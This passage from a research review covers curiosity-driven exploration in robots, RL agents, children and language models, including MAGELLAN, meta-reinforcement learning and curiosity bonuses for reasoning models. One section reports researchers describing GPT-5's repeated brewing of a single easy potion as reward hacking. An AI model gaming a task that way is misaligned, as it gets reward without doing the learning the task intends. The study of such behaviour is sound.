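The search keeps the first pair that passes and then starts again. It favours pairs that are short to describe and quick to check, so the next task tends to be only slightly beyond what the solver can already do. For example, if a solver that has learned to sort three numbers can already sort four without further training, sorting four doesn't count as a new task. Sorting five counts if the solver fails at it and a small change fixes the problem. Doing an old task with less time or memory can also count.

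Schmidhuber points out that searching for both problems and solutions can be easier than searching for solutions alone, because the program is free to pick a problem it can solve quickly. Most of the work may go into checking that the solver hasn't forgotten anything. A looser version of the method allows some forgetting, as long as average performance on the old tasks doesn't fall.

Schmidhuber took the idea from babies, who seem to invent little tasks and get bored with them once they know the solution. The 2011 paper mainly describes a design, and its experiments were published separately. Unlike the robot dog, the program doesn't need to estimate a rate of progress, because a task either extends what the solver can do or doesn't.

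In *asymmetric self-play*, a second player sets the goals. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017), a player called Alice proposes a task and another called Bob tries to do it. The rewards in this game are purely internal. The game is meant to teach Bob enough about the environment to cope with a separate task with sparse rewards.

Alice looks for things that Bob can't do well, so Bob gets different practice than a count-based bonus would encourage. If Bob has been in a room many times, the bonus for going there is close to zero, but Alice should keep sending Bob back if Bob still has trouble reaching it. The design assigns goal-setting to Alice and practice to Bob, but the two aren't independent, because Alice's best choice of task changes whenever Bob improves.

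### Choosing among thousands of goals

A robot with a dozen goals can periodically test itself on each one. This becomes impractical when goals are sentences, because even a small vocabulary allows an enormous number of them. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in a text game called Little-Zoo, where a goal combines an instruction, such as "grow lion", with the objects in the scene. Many combinations are impossible. For instance, a lion can't grow in a scene without water, because the agent must first grow a plant, which needs water. In the main experiment, the agent had 25,000 goals. About 80% were impossible, and only 0.1%, or about 25, involved growing a carnivore.

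MAGELLAN estimates the agent's progress on a goal g as

progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

where C is the predicted chance of success. If the chance of growing a lion has risen from 0.2 to 0.5, progress is 0.3. It is also 0.3 if the chance has fallen from 0.9 to 0.6, so the agent goes back to skills it is losing. A goal that it always achieves, or never achieves, scores 0.

Estimating C without testing every goal is difficult. The agent is a small language model, and MAGELLAN trains a second copy of that model to predict success from the goal's wording and scene. The copy learns to represent similar goals in similar ways, so one success at growing a lion also raises its prediction for growing a tiger. A method that keeps a separate tally for each goal would leave its estimate for the tiger unchanged.

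Gaven and colleagues trained the same agent with four ways of choosing goals: MAGELLAN, separate tallies, uniform random choice, and tallies for groups of goals defined by experts. After 500,000 attempts, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach 90% success in every category. The agent learned faster with the expert groups, mainly because one of them contained all the impossible goals and the agent could discard it at once. On goals the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's predicted chance of success was off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for the separate tallies and 0.09 for the expert groups.

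Only the method of choosing goals changed, so these results are good evidence that the choice itself matters. But they come from one small model in one controlled game, and Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising them to open-ended learning in the real world. MAGELLAN also chooses its goals from a list someone else supplied.

A designer can instead ask a language model which goals are interesting. An agent that chooses goals by learning progress alone can keep improving at endless trivial variations of the same task. A language model may be able to rule these out because it has learned from human writing what people tend to find worthwhile. The agent's interests would then come partly from human tastes as well as its own history of learning.

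### A curious robot that learned commands

The idea that play helps a learner acquire language has a precedent in robotics. *Discovering communication* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2006) used a progress-seeking robot to investigate the hypothesis that children discover communication by exploring and playing. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025) tested how much curiosity speeds up the learning of commands. This study came from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology and was published in *Science Advances* in 2026.

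Their simulated robot has two wheels, a jointed arm, a low-resolution camera and touch sensors. In each trial, a tutor gives it a command such as "push red pillar left", built from six verbs, six colours and five objects. That makes 180 possible commands, of which the robot trained on only 60. It gets a task reward for doing what the tutor asked. A second voice names any goal it achieves, even if this wasn't the one in the command. The robot's total reward is

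task reward + η × information gain + α × randomness of movement

where η and α are weights. The comparison robots had the same design without the information-gain term. There were ten robots in each condition, and the test was their success on the 120 commands they hadn't trained on.

| Condition | Training epochs | Success on new commands |
|---|---|---|
| Full curiosity | 60,000 | 85.1% |
| No curiosity | 60,000 | 41% |
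| No curiosity | 120,000 | 80.8% |

The robots without curiosity needed twice as much training to reach a similar level, and Tinker and colleagues conclude that curiosity speeds up this kind of learning but isn't necessary for it. Robots that were curious about what they saw and felt, but not about the second voice, did better than the incurious robots and worse than the fully curious ones. The variety of commands also mattered. When the vocabulary allowed only 48 commands and the robots again trained on a third of them, fully curious robots succeeded on 29% of the new ones, which is lower than the incurious robots' score with the full vocabulary after the same amount of training.

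Halfway through training, the curious robots often did things that had nothing to do with the command. According to OIST's press release, *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, they kept knocking objects over although no task required it. Tinker says in the release that this play-like behaviour, reinforced by curiosity, helped the robots understand language faster. The experiment doesn't establish that, because it removed curiosity, not play, and the benefit could have come from other effects of the information-gain reward. The paper illustrates the behaviour with a video, which is weaker evidence than a count of how often robots with and without curiosity did it.

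The behaviour also has a plain explanation, since the robot is rewarded for information and a half-trained robot gets new information by knocking an object over. By the end of training, it carried out its commands quickly and accurately. This robot isn't autotelic, because the tutor chose every goal. Jun Tani, the study's senior author, cautions in the press release that "the robots are not thinking like children".

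### Does a progress measure leave room for play?

Designers can quite easily change one part of these systems at a time, but the effects of the parts are harder to separate. Goal exploration has one part that generates goals, another that chooses among them and a third that practises them. Gaven and colleagues changed only the second. When their agent chose goals uniformly, about four-fifths of its practice went to goals it could never achieve, so the same practice algorithm achieved much less. In both goal exploration and MAGELLAN, the choice of goals depends on one estimate of learning progress. If the estimate is wrong, the agent practises the wrong goals and collects poor data for its next estimate.

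Oudeyer and colleagues describe the essence of play as doing something for its own sake, not as a step towards solving a practical problem. Their robot dog arguably meets this standard. It got no task reward for biting the toy, and it didn't calculate that biting would be useful later. Its designers wanted it to acquire useful skills, but that doesn't rule out play, because a kitten's pouncing also has a use the kitten doesn't know about.

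A bigger problem is that the robot was pursuing progress in prediction, and biting was only a means to it. It would have dropped biting for any activity in which its errors were falling faster, and biting stopped earning a reward once the robot could predict the result. Many dogs, by contrast, keep fetching sticks long after they have mastered it, and young children ask for the same game again and again. Repetition is one of Burghardt's criteria for play in animals, but a progress-seeking agent repeats an activity only while it is still improving or has begun to forget.

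Some psychology supports using progress to choose goals. Oudeyer and colleagues cite Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's theory of flow, in which people find an activity rewarding in itself when its difficulty matches their skill well. A child who makes a mastered game harder, or changes its rules, fits that theory. A progress measure could produce the same behaviour in an agent with a rich enough supply of goals, but it doesn't account for happily repeating something easy. When MAGELLAN estimates zero progress for every goal, the agent picks at random, so it has no reason to return to a goal it once practised.

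## Experiments in which exploration is learned without a bonus

Researchers have also trained agents without a curiosity reward to see whether an agent learns to explore simply because exploring earns more reward from its task. The usual method is meta-reinforcement learning, which trains one agent on many related tasks.

Suppose the robot gets a new office building every day and makes two visits to it. The rewarded room stays in the same place for both visits. The robot remembers its first visit during the second, but the training program wipes its memory before the next building. Over thousands of buildings, the program trains the robot to maximise

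reward on visit 1 + reward on visit 2

This sum has no term for novelty, but training still favours good searching, because a robot that searches well on the first visit can walk straight to the room on the second. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as an implicit need to explore a new task quickly.

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the weights of the robot's neural network from building to building. Within a building the weights stay fixed, and the robot adapts more quickly, using only what it remembers. If training succeeds, its policy approximates that of the ideal explorer.

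### Early demonstrations

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained an agent in this way on small random mazes, with two episodes in each. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a target and a small penalty for every step. In new mazes, its successful routes averaged 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second. It occasionally forgot where the target was and searched again.

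The same method learned to play slot machines with several arms. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, it earned 83.5 on average, about the same as the best hand-designed strategy, while random play earned 49.9. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned 439 and the hand-designed strategy earned 464. The network matched the hand-designed strategy when Duan and colleagues trained it to copy that strategy's choices, so it was capable of exploring well, but training on reward had not produced that behavior.

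Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, tested whether an agent would give up reward for information. Their simulated slot machine had 11 arms and allowed five pulls. One arm gave a reward of 5, nine gave 1, and the last gave between 0.1 and 1, with the exact amount indicating which arm gave 5. The trained agent pulled the informative arm once and then the best arm four times, for an average total of 20.55. Trying the other arms one by one until finding the best would average only 11. Training included a term that encouraged random variation in actions, which Wang and colleagues reduced to zero by the end, but no bonus for novelty or information.

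*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) extended the method to simulated 3D worlds with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, had to work out hidden rules, such as which two objects turn into a third when they touch. Each trial lasted 10 to 40 seconds, and AdA kept its memory from one trial to the next. In an unfamiliar task, it tried different combinations of objects until one worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently. On 30 hand-written tasks, AdA improved in about as many trials as human players did. It failed some tasks that people could solve, including one that required using an object as a tool.

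AdA earned reward only for meeting the goal, but the training program chose its tasks. The program estimated how far AdA was from its best possible performance on each task and favoured the tasks with the largest gap. Agents trained on tasks chosen uniformly at random did much worse. Autotelic agents choose their own goals in a similar way, by learning progress. AdA needed no curiosity bonus, but it also didn't have to find out which tasks were worth practising.

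### Three conditions for exploration

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tried to identify what makes this work. They proposed that an agent trained only on task reward will explore under three conditions:

- Recurring structure: the same task comes back often enough for early discoveries to stay useful.
- Memory: the agent can use what happened in earlier episodes.
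- Long-horizon credit: training connects an early search with the later rewards it makes possible.

They tested these conditions on a machine with three arms, each of which gave a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability and otherwise 0. After every episode the arms had a 1-in-n chance of changing, so they stayed the same for n episodes on average. The other test was Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes, where the agent received a reward of 1/t for reaching the goal in t steps. The grid also changed after n episodes on average.

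Rentschler and Roberts used Llama 3.2, a language model with three billion parameters, as the agent and retrained it to estimate the value of each action from the agent's recent history. They removed the conditions one at a time by shortening the blocks, cutting the number of tokens (small pieces of text or data) the agent could remember, or setting the discount factor for later episodes to 0. On their scale, random play scores 0 and an agent that already knows the best actions scores 1.

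| Setting | Three arms | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions met (30 episodes, 1,024 tokens) | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| Blocks of 10 episodes | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| Blocks of 3 episodes | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| Blocks of 1 episode | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Memory of 128 tokens | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.052 | – |
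| No credit from later episodes | little change | 0.408 |

With all conditions met, the agent beat an ε-greedy strategy, which scored 0.499 on the three arms. More memory didn't always help, as the agent scored higher on the three arms with 256 tokens than with 1,024.

The scores measure reward, so low scores for short blocks and short memories do not prove that the agent stopped exploring. If the arms change after every episode, nothing an agent learns can help it, and even one that never stopped exploring would score about 0. Records of where the agent went in Frozen Lake are more direct evidence of exploration. In one grid, it spread outwards from the start during the first few episodes and later kept mostly to routes towards the goal. In some runs it never found the goal. In others it found the goal early by chance and stopped exploring, as one would expect if it valued information only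 for the reward it could bring.

### Exploring without looking ahead

Rentschler and Roberts expected exploration to disappear when they removed long-horizon credit, since an agent credited only for reward in the current episode gains nothing by exploring for the sake of later ones. In Frozen Lake the score fell from 0.670 to 0.408, but on the three-armed bandit the agent did about as well as before.

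They suggest that it was doing something like Thompson sampling, an old strategy that explores without planning ahead. Before each pull, the strategy draws a plausible payout rate for each arm from its current beliefs, then pulls the arm with the highest draw. Suppose one arm has paid 60 times in 100 pulls and another has failed on its only pull. If all payout rates were equally likely at the start, the strategy has about a 16% chance of pulling the second arm next. More pulls narrow the range of plausible rates, and the strategy settles on one arm.

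A network that estimates average reward shouldn't behave like this, because it would always choose the arm with the higher average. Rentschler and Roberts propose that small differences in a long history push the model's estimates up or down, much as random draws would. In repeated runs with the same arms, the agent's choices varied at first and became more consistent with experience. This pattern fits their explanation, but a purely greedy agent could also produce it if its first few pulls happened to give different rewards in each run. Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge that they have no theoretical proof of the mechanism.

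Their title also overstates what the experiment shows. The agent never had to explore during training, because Rentschler and Roberts generated all the training data in advance with uniformly random actions. They also filled the agent's memory with random play before each test. Random play is enough to sample three arms or reach the goal in a small grid, but in the building where the robot must pick 15 correct doors in a row, it would almost certainly produce no success to learn from. The agent was also a language model pretrained on text, which may account for some of its behaviour. The experiment does show that a trained agent can search usefully without ever having been rewarded for searching.

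### Language-model agents that learn from failed attempts

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied the idea to Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The agent gets up to three attempts at the same task. After a failure, it writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which it can read during the next attempt. Training gives each action credit for

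reward in this attempt + 0.6 × reward in the next + 0.36 × reward in the one after

Under ordinary training, a failed attempt earns nothing even if it reveals the solution. Here, a failure followed by a success is worth 0.6.

Jiang and colleagues compared this method with the best of four ordinary reinforcement learning methods, giving each the same number of attempts per training update. They tested the agents on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes; MineSweeper, a game about locating hidden mines; and Webshop, a simulated online shop. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent solved on the first attempt and within three attempts.

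| Task | Ordinary, 1 attempt | Ordinary, 3 attempts | Meta-trained, 1 attempt | Meta-trained, 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

In MineSweeper and Webshop, the meta-trained agent did worse on its first attempt and much better by its third, which is consistent with using the first attempt partly to gather information. Nothing is hidden in Sokoban, so the gain there more likely came from trying different plans. The benefit also carried over to new kinds of household task in a text-based world. After training on four other kinds of task, the meta-trained agent succeeded in 81% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58% for the ordinary agent.

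Much of the agent's performance came from its written reflections. When it could reread its past moves but not its reflections, its Sokoban score fell from 55.9% to 34.8%. With the reflections alone, it did slightly better than with both. Because the designers prompted the agent to reflect, its exploration depended on an instruction as well as on the task reward.

Several projects extend this approach. *MAGE* (2026) trains agents using only the reward from the final episode and reports that they adapt to new opponents. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) finds similar gains for agents that search for information, and *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) finds that the benefit grows with model size.

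### A search that discovers curiosity

A designer can also let a computer search for the curiosity bonus. Singh and colleagues had earlier done this for simple rewards in tiny worlds. In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (2020), Alet, Schneider and colleagues searched for whole programs that compute an intrinsic reward. They combined up to seven building blocks, such as neural networks and memory buffers, which gave about 52,000 usable programs. They tried half of these on a simple grid and scored each by how many different squares the agent visited.

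The best program was one that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had proposed. It trains a network to guess the agent's last action from the situation the agent is now in, and it pays the agent when two successive situations lead to very different guesses. A further search, on a game about landing a spacecraft, looked for the best way to combine an intrinsic reward i with the task reward r:

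combined reward = [(1 + i − t/T) × i + (t/T) × r] / (1 + i)

where t is the agent's age and T is the length of its life. At the start of life this equals i. At the end, if i is small, it is almost exactly r. The search had arrived at a curiosity that fades with age, much like the one Byrnes recommends for a human-like AI.

Alet and colleagues then tested the 16 best programs on two simulated walking robots. The programs did about as well as three published bonuses and clearly better than constant or random rewards. The search on the grid selected for exploration directly, and people had supplied the building blocks, so the result doesn't show that task reward alone produces curiosity. But it does show that a curiosity mechanism can be a separate, removable part even when no person designed it. In a meta-trained agent, by contrast, the tendency to explore is spread through the network's weights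 and can't be removed by setting a term to zero.

### When task reward is not enough

Task reward can also teach an agent not to explore. In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) tested methods on a slot machine with several arms, one of which always gave a good reward but not the best one. Duan and colleagues' method earned 56 on average, while a standard formula that gives rarely tried arms a bonus earned 117. Early in training, an agent that finds the best arm doesn't reliably return to it, so exploring lowers its total reward. Training therefore discourages exploration before the agent has learned to benefit from it, and further training doesn't help.

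Norman and Clune's solution was to train two policies. They trained one to score as highly as possible and rewarded the other when its discoveries helped the first score higher. Together the policies earned 128. Exploration is again a separate part of the design, although its reward comes entirely from the task.

Sparse reward causes a different problem, because the agent may never succeed often enough to learn the best way to search. Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of treasure hidden in tall grass beside a mountain. Climbing the mountain to look for it is better than combing the grass, but an agent can learn this only if it tries climbing during training. They added bonuses for novelty and prediction error and gradually removed them during training. The trained agent explored without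 bonuses, but it had needed them to learn how. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *MetaCURE*, also found that Duan and colleagues' method handled a simple navigation task with sparse reward but failed on more complex simulated robots. Their own agent was rewarded for gaining information about which task it faced, and it did far worse without that reward.

An agent may therefore keep exploring after its curiosity module is removed, either because it learned to explore from the task reward or because it keeps the habit after the bonus is gone. But these experiments don't show that task reward alone can produce exploration in long tasks where success is extremely rare. Duan and colleagues' mazes allowed at most 250 steps per episode during training, and AdA's trials lasted at most 300. Random play needs far more steps than that to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge.

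## Studies that compare agents with children and adults

Many curiosity rewards began as guesses about what makes people and animals explore. Researchers can check such a guess by putting people and agents in the same game, or by testing which formula best predicts people's choices. They can't remove the curiosity reward from a child as they can from an agent, though, so most of this evidence is correlational.

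### One game for people and agents

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) used Crafter, a simple game in the style of Minecraft. The player gathers wood and stone, makes tools, fights monsters, and has to eat, drink and sleep to stay alive. Some achievements depend on others. For example, the player has to collect wood and build a table before making a pickaxe.

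The study covers 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12. The researchers recruited 51 children, but the game was too hard for those under eight. Participants learned what the buttons did and could then play for up to 20 minutes, with no stated aim and no visible score. Three kinds of agent trained for a million steps each, with 13 copies of each kind. One received a reward for novelty, another for the variety of situations it encountered, and the third for staying alive and unlocking achievements. A fourth kind acted at random.

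From each player's record, the researchers calculated entropy (the variety of situations), information gain and empowerment (control over what happens next). They approximated information gain by how unfamiliar the player's actions were on average, so the first use of an action in a given situation counted as 0.69 and the tenth as 0.10. They added up empowerment over all situations and treated the result of any action the player had never tried as unpredictable.

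*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues), as published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, reports that entropy, empowerment and information gain all correlated with progress in both children and adults. In children, entropy and empowerment correlated more strongly with progress than information gain did. The 2025 preprint found significant correlations only for entropy and empowerment, so the result for information gain is less secure. A player can get a lot of information gain by trying every button everywhere, although most of the buttons do nothing.

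Entropy rose quickly, then levelled off, while empowerment climbed steadily. Lidayan and colleagues take this to mean that early exploration is aimed at finding new situations and later exploration at gaining control.

Much of this pattern could come from the definitions. Suppose a player meets ten new situations every few minutes, and spends equal time and has 1 bit of control in each. After 10, 20, 30 and 40 situations, the entropy is 3.3, 4.3, 4.9 and 5.3 bits, so its growth slows. Total empowerment is 10, 20, 30 and 40 bits, so it grows steadily, even though the player's interests never change. The observed pattern also appeared in agents that received rewards only for survival and achievements.

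The correlations with progress have a similar weakness. An achievement in Crafter marks a change that the player can bring about, so unlocking one almost automatically adds a new situation and gives the player more control.

Adults explored better than the curiosity-driven agents on every measure, and the agents needed more than 100 times as many steps to reach similar performance. Much of the gap may come from prior knowledge of the game, since 54% of the adults and 77% of the children had played Minecraft before. The agents' rewards also didn't work entirely as intended, as the agent rewarded for entropy ended up with less of it than the other trained agents.

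The preprint also examined what players said to themselves. Children who stated goals, such as "I need meat!", in a larger share of their remarks tended to reach more achievements, with a correlation of 0.8. Asking questions had no such link. The result fits the idea that setting goals helps exploration, but the study included only ten children, and a child who is doing well may have more goals to talk about.

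### Do people follow their own progress?

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten, Kaushik and colleagues showed 382 people cartoon monsters from four families. In each round, a person saw one monster, guessed which of two foods it liked, and learned the answer. In the easiest family, one visible feature determined the food. The second family added an irrelevant feature, and the third required combining two features. In the fourth, the food was random, so there was nothing to learn. Everyone made 15 compulsory guesses about each family, then 250 more, choosing the family each time.

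The researchers told about half the participants to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test. These people spent 37% of their free guesses on the random family, more than on any other. The rest, who had no such instruction, spent 23% on it and preferred the easiest family. People can evidently get stuck on a noisy TV too, especially when they are trying to learn and don't know that the task can't be learned.

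To find out what guided the choices, the researchers fitted a formula to each person's record:

appeal of a family = w₁ × recent success + w₂ × recent progress

Recent success is the number of correct answers in the last 15 guesses about that family, and progress is the difference in success between the earlier and later parts of those guesses. A negative w₁ means the person prefers families where they make many mistakes. For more than 70% of people, the formula with both terms fitted better than a formula with either term alone, even after a penalty for its extra weight.

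Following progress also seemed to help people learn. Of the people whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought difficulty. After about 80 guesses, the difficulty-seekers increasingly chose the random family, as an agent rewarded for prediction error would.

In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues gave people a task with several unfamiliar environments. People stayed longer where they were learning faster. When they moved on, both the progress they expected and how new a place looked influenced where they went.

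### Does an answer use curiosity up?

In Berlyne's theory, curiosity is a state of arousal that subsides once an animal has investigated. Engineers often describe human curiosity in a similar way. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information*, for example, describes it as gradually satisfied as information accumulates. *A reward-learning framework of knowledge acquisition* develops the opposite view, that gaining knowledge is itself a reward and so strengthens the habit of seeking it.

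Columbia University neuroscientists, including Yaniv Abir and Daphna Shohamy, tested the two views in *Learning Reinforces Curiosity*. They showed 5,831 people trivia questions and household tips, such as which snack makes good kindling. Each person chose whether to wait for an answer or skip it, and rated how satisfying the answers were. People were more curious after a satisfying answer than after a disappointing one, but only about questions related to what they had just learned. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Satisfying Our Curiosity Makes Us More Curious, Not Less* (2026), Shohamy compares this to following links from one article to the next.

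This is evidence against models that treat curiosity as a single appetite, like hunger, which any good answer reduces. It doesn't show that people stay curious about a question after they know the answer, because the study compared good answers with bad ones and measured interest in the next question. The result is therefore compatible with Ady and colleagues' rule that a learner stops looking once it has its answer. People also judged for themselves which answers were satisfying, so an existing interest in history, for example, could explain part of the link between one history question and the next.

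A bonus that fades can produce similar behaviour. Suppose the office robot earns a novelty bonus once for each book in a library. The learning rule raises the robot's estimate of the library's value, so the robot returns for other books. The finding is harder to reconcile with bonuses that also fade for similar things, such as pseudo-counts and random network distillation, which give less reward for a screen that resembles earlier ones. With such a bonus, a good answer about Roman roads should make a question about Roman bridges less attractive, but people became more interested.

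### How language models choose what to learn

Designers who let a language model pick interesting goals rely on it to choose much as people do. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. In each of 144 free rounds, the player chose one of six potions and then guessed its recipe, which had two or four ingredients in a fixed order. Some recipes contained clues to others. The game ended with a surprise test on all six. People earned nothing extra for learning the recipes, so any effort to learn them was largely their own choice.

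The researchers ran each model 50 times on a text version of the game. They measured the variety of its goals as entropy, which is 0 if a player always picks the same potion and 1.79 if it picks all six equally often.

| Player | Variety of goals | Repeated the last goal | Correct in free rounds | Correct in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.67 | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 53% | 70% | 99% |
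| Centaur | 1.41 | 35% | 26% | 17% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 93% | 7% | 16% |

The figure for people corresponds to an even choice among about five potions, and GPT-5's to little more than one. The gap is about eleven times the standard deviation among the people. GPT-5 typically found one easy recipe and kept brewing it, which is why it did well in the free rounds and badly in the test. Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking. That may be too strong, since nobody had asked the model to learn the other recipes, although most of the people learned them without being asked.

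Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, came much closer to people than GPT-5, Qwen3 and Claude did in the variety of its goals, but it switched goals more often than people and learned far fewer recipes. Neither telling models to act as human participants nor replacing potions with acrobatic moves or invented words helped much. Asking GPT-5 to reason step by step reduced its variety further, to 0.04. The same request raised Gemini's variety to 1.70, about the human level, but Gemini then repeated goals less often than people did and went through all six in order more often.

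The main models date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the main experiment. A later model, GPT-5.4, played the same on-screen game as the people, and the researchers' conclusions didn't change. The lack of variety between runs is less surprising, because 50 copies of one network should vary less than 50 people, but it still matters to a designer who wants the model to represent a range of human interests.

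### Matching curves and matching mechanisms

Francesco Poli's team at the University of Cambridge tried building infants' behaviour into neural networks (abstract reproduced in Bownds, 2026, *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions*). The team first studied how 275 infants aged 8 to 15 months explored. They then let networks choose which of 20 cognitive tasks to practise, under physical constraints like those on a brain. The networks developed an architecture like the adult brain's, and the changes in their connections resembled human development. They could also combine what they had learned in new ways. The team concludes that infant-like curiosity and brain-like constraints are enough to produce these features.

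A machine-written news brief, DoNews' *研究发现好奇心驱动类脑结构演化* (2026), adds that the infant data came from eye tracking and that the team trained thousands of networks. By its account, a network switched tasks when its speed of learning crossed a threshold. Highly curious networks reportedly reached a stage that matched a human age of about 20, while less curious ones stopped at about 9. DoNews offers the brief for reference only, so these details are provisional.

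If they are right, the comparison is good evidence that curiosity changes how these networks develop, but much weaker evidence about infants. Bownds cautions that reproducing selected properties of the brain doesn't show that infant brains develop by the same algorithm. An "age" of 20 means that some measurements of the network look like those of a 20-year-old's brain. Choosing for oneself also doesn't always help real children. *No evidence for curiosity-driven information selection advantage in infants' novel word learning* compared 20- to 23-month-olds who could choose what to see next with others who learned passively, and found no advantage for those who chose.

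The robots of Tinker and colleagues reproduced another pattern in human learning, in which performance gets worse before it improves again. This happens when a child who used to say "went" starts saying "goed". The cause may be different in a robot that learns commands about coloured pillars. Similarly, an observer couldn't tell from the number of worms a simulated bird caught whether it had a recency reward or a memory.

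*The Curious U* points out that several distinct algorithms fit the description "learning progress". *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) argues for a version that ignores whether performance rose or fell, as MAGELLAN's does. This version and the ordinary one give the same number while a person is steadily improving, so experimenters can tell them apart only by observing what people do when they get worse.

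### Separate motives in one brain

In these studies, people respond to variety, control, difficulty, progress and novelty, often at the same time. The mix seems to vary with age. In the Crafter preprint, children matched adults on information gain but had less empowerment, so they tried unfamiliar actions as readily as adults but gained less control from them. This difference could mean that the brain has separate mechanisms whose strengths change with age, but it could equally mean that one mechanism produces different behaviour as knowledge and memory improve.

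Brain scans don't settle whether curiosity has its own mechanism. *Neural responses to state curiosity in young children* cites evidence that decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger both activate the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward circuitry. Activity could overlap this way even if the mechanisms were separate. An artificial agent computes its curiosity bonus separately and then adds it to the task reward. If the brain does something similar, a scan of the region where the two are combined would show activity for both.

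A better test is to change one motive and see whether the others stay the same. The instructions in the monster experiment partly did this. The average weight on recent success was 0.26 among people free to do as they liked, which favours easy families, and −0.23 among those told to learn, which favours hard ones. The average weight on progress hardly differed, at 0.08 and 0.06, and the two weights were uncorrelated across people. Ten and colleagues conclude that success and progress influence choices in different ways. Of these human studies, theirs comes closest to showing that two motives have separable effects. But the weights are parameters in the researchers' formula, and the weight on progress varied so much between people that its average describes few of them well.

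## Training and testing language models for curiosity

GPT-5's habit of brewing one potion over and over resembles a problem in training language models to reason. Reinforcement learning makes a model better at reaching correct answers, but often leaves it with fewer ways of reaching them. Several research groups have tried to prevent this with a curiosity bonus, which others had used for Atari agents. Critics say that a bonus for unusual answers has little to do with curiosity. Tests also suggest that language-model agents often fail to follow up even very useful surprises.

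### Why training on checkable answers narrows a model

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a question, such as a mathematics problem, and a program checks each final answer. A common method called GRPO then compares the answers with one another:

credit for an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

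Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and two answers out of eight are correct. Each correct answer gets a credit of about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training then makes every token of the correct answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely.

Training can reward only the solutions that the model writes. Suppose it can solve a problem in two ways, and uses one of them 50% of the time and the other 5%. In a group of eight attempts, there is a 66% chance that the rarer method never appears. When it doesn't appear, training strengthens the common method, and the rarer one is likely to have an even smaller share of the next group. The checker gives no extra reward for a second way of solving the problem, so nothing counteracts this drift. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as premature convergence. Its usual symptom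 is "entropy collapse", a sharp fall in the randomness of the model's choice of each next token.

Older remedies don't transfer easily to this setting. Dai and colleagues first tried visit counts, converting each answer into a list of numbers and counting similar lists as visits to the same cell. Most answers landed in the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts hardly distinguished one line of reasoning from another. Developers can also reward randomness directly. But that reward depends only on how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens, not on which token it picks, so it doesn't penalise a confident mistake.

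### A bonus for unlikely answers

The method that Dai and colleagues settled on, Curiosity-Driven Exploration or CDE, has two versions. One uses the actor, which is the model that writes the answers. It gives a larger bonus to answers that the model was unlikely to write:

B = −(1/T) Σ log P(token)

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and P is the probability the model gave to each one. This is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. If the typical token (the geometric mean) had a probability of 0.9, B is 0.11. If it had a probability of 0.75, B is 0.29.

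Paid without a limit, this bonus would reward nonsense, because a model gives nonsense very low probabilities. Dai and colleagues therefore cap it at a fraction of the task reward r:

total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × B)

The weight ω falls during training, and in the experiments κ was 3 and α was 1. With ω at 1, the four possible cases look like this:

| Answer | Typical token probability | Bonus | Total reward |
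|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and likely | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| Correct and unlikely | 0.75 | 0.29 | 1.29 |
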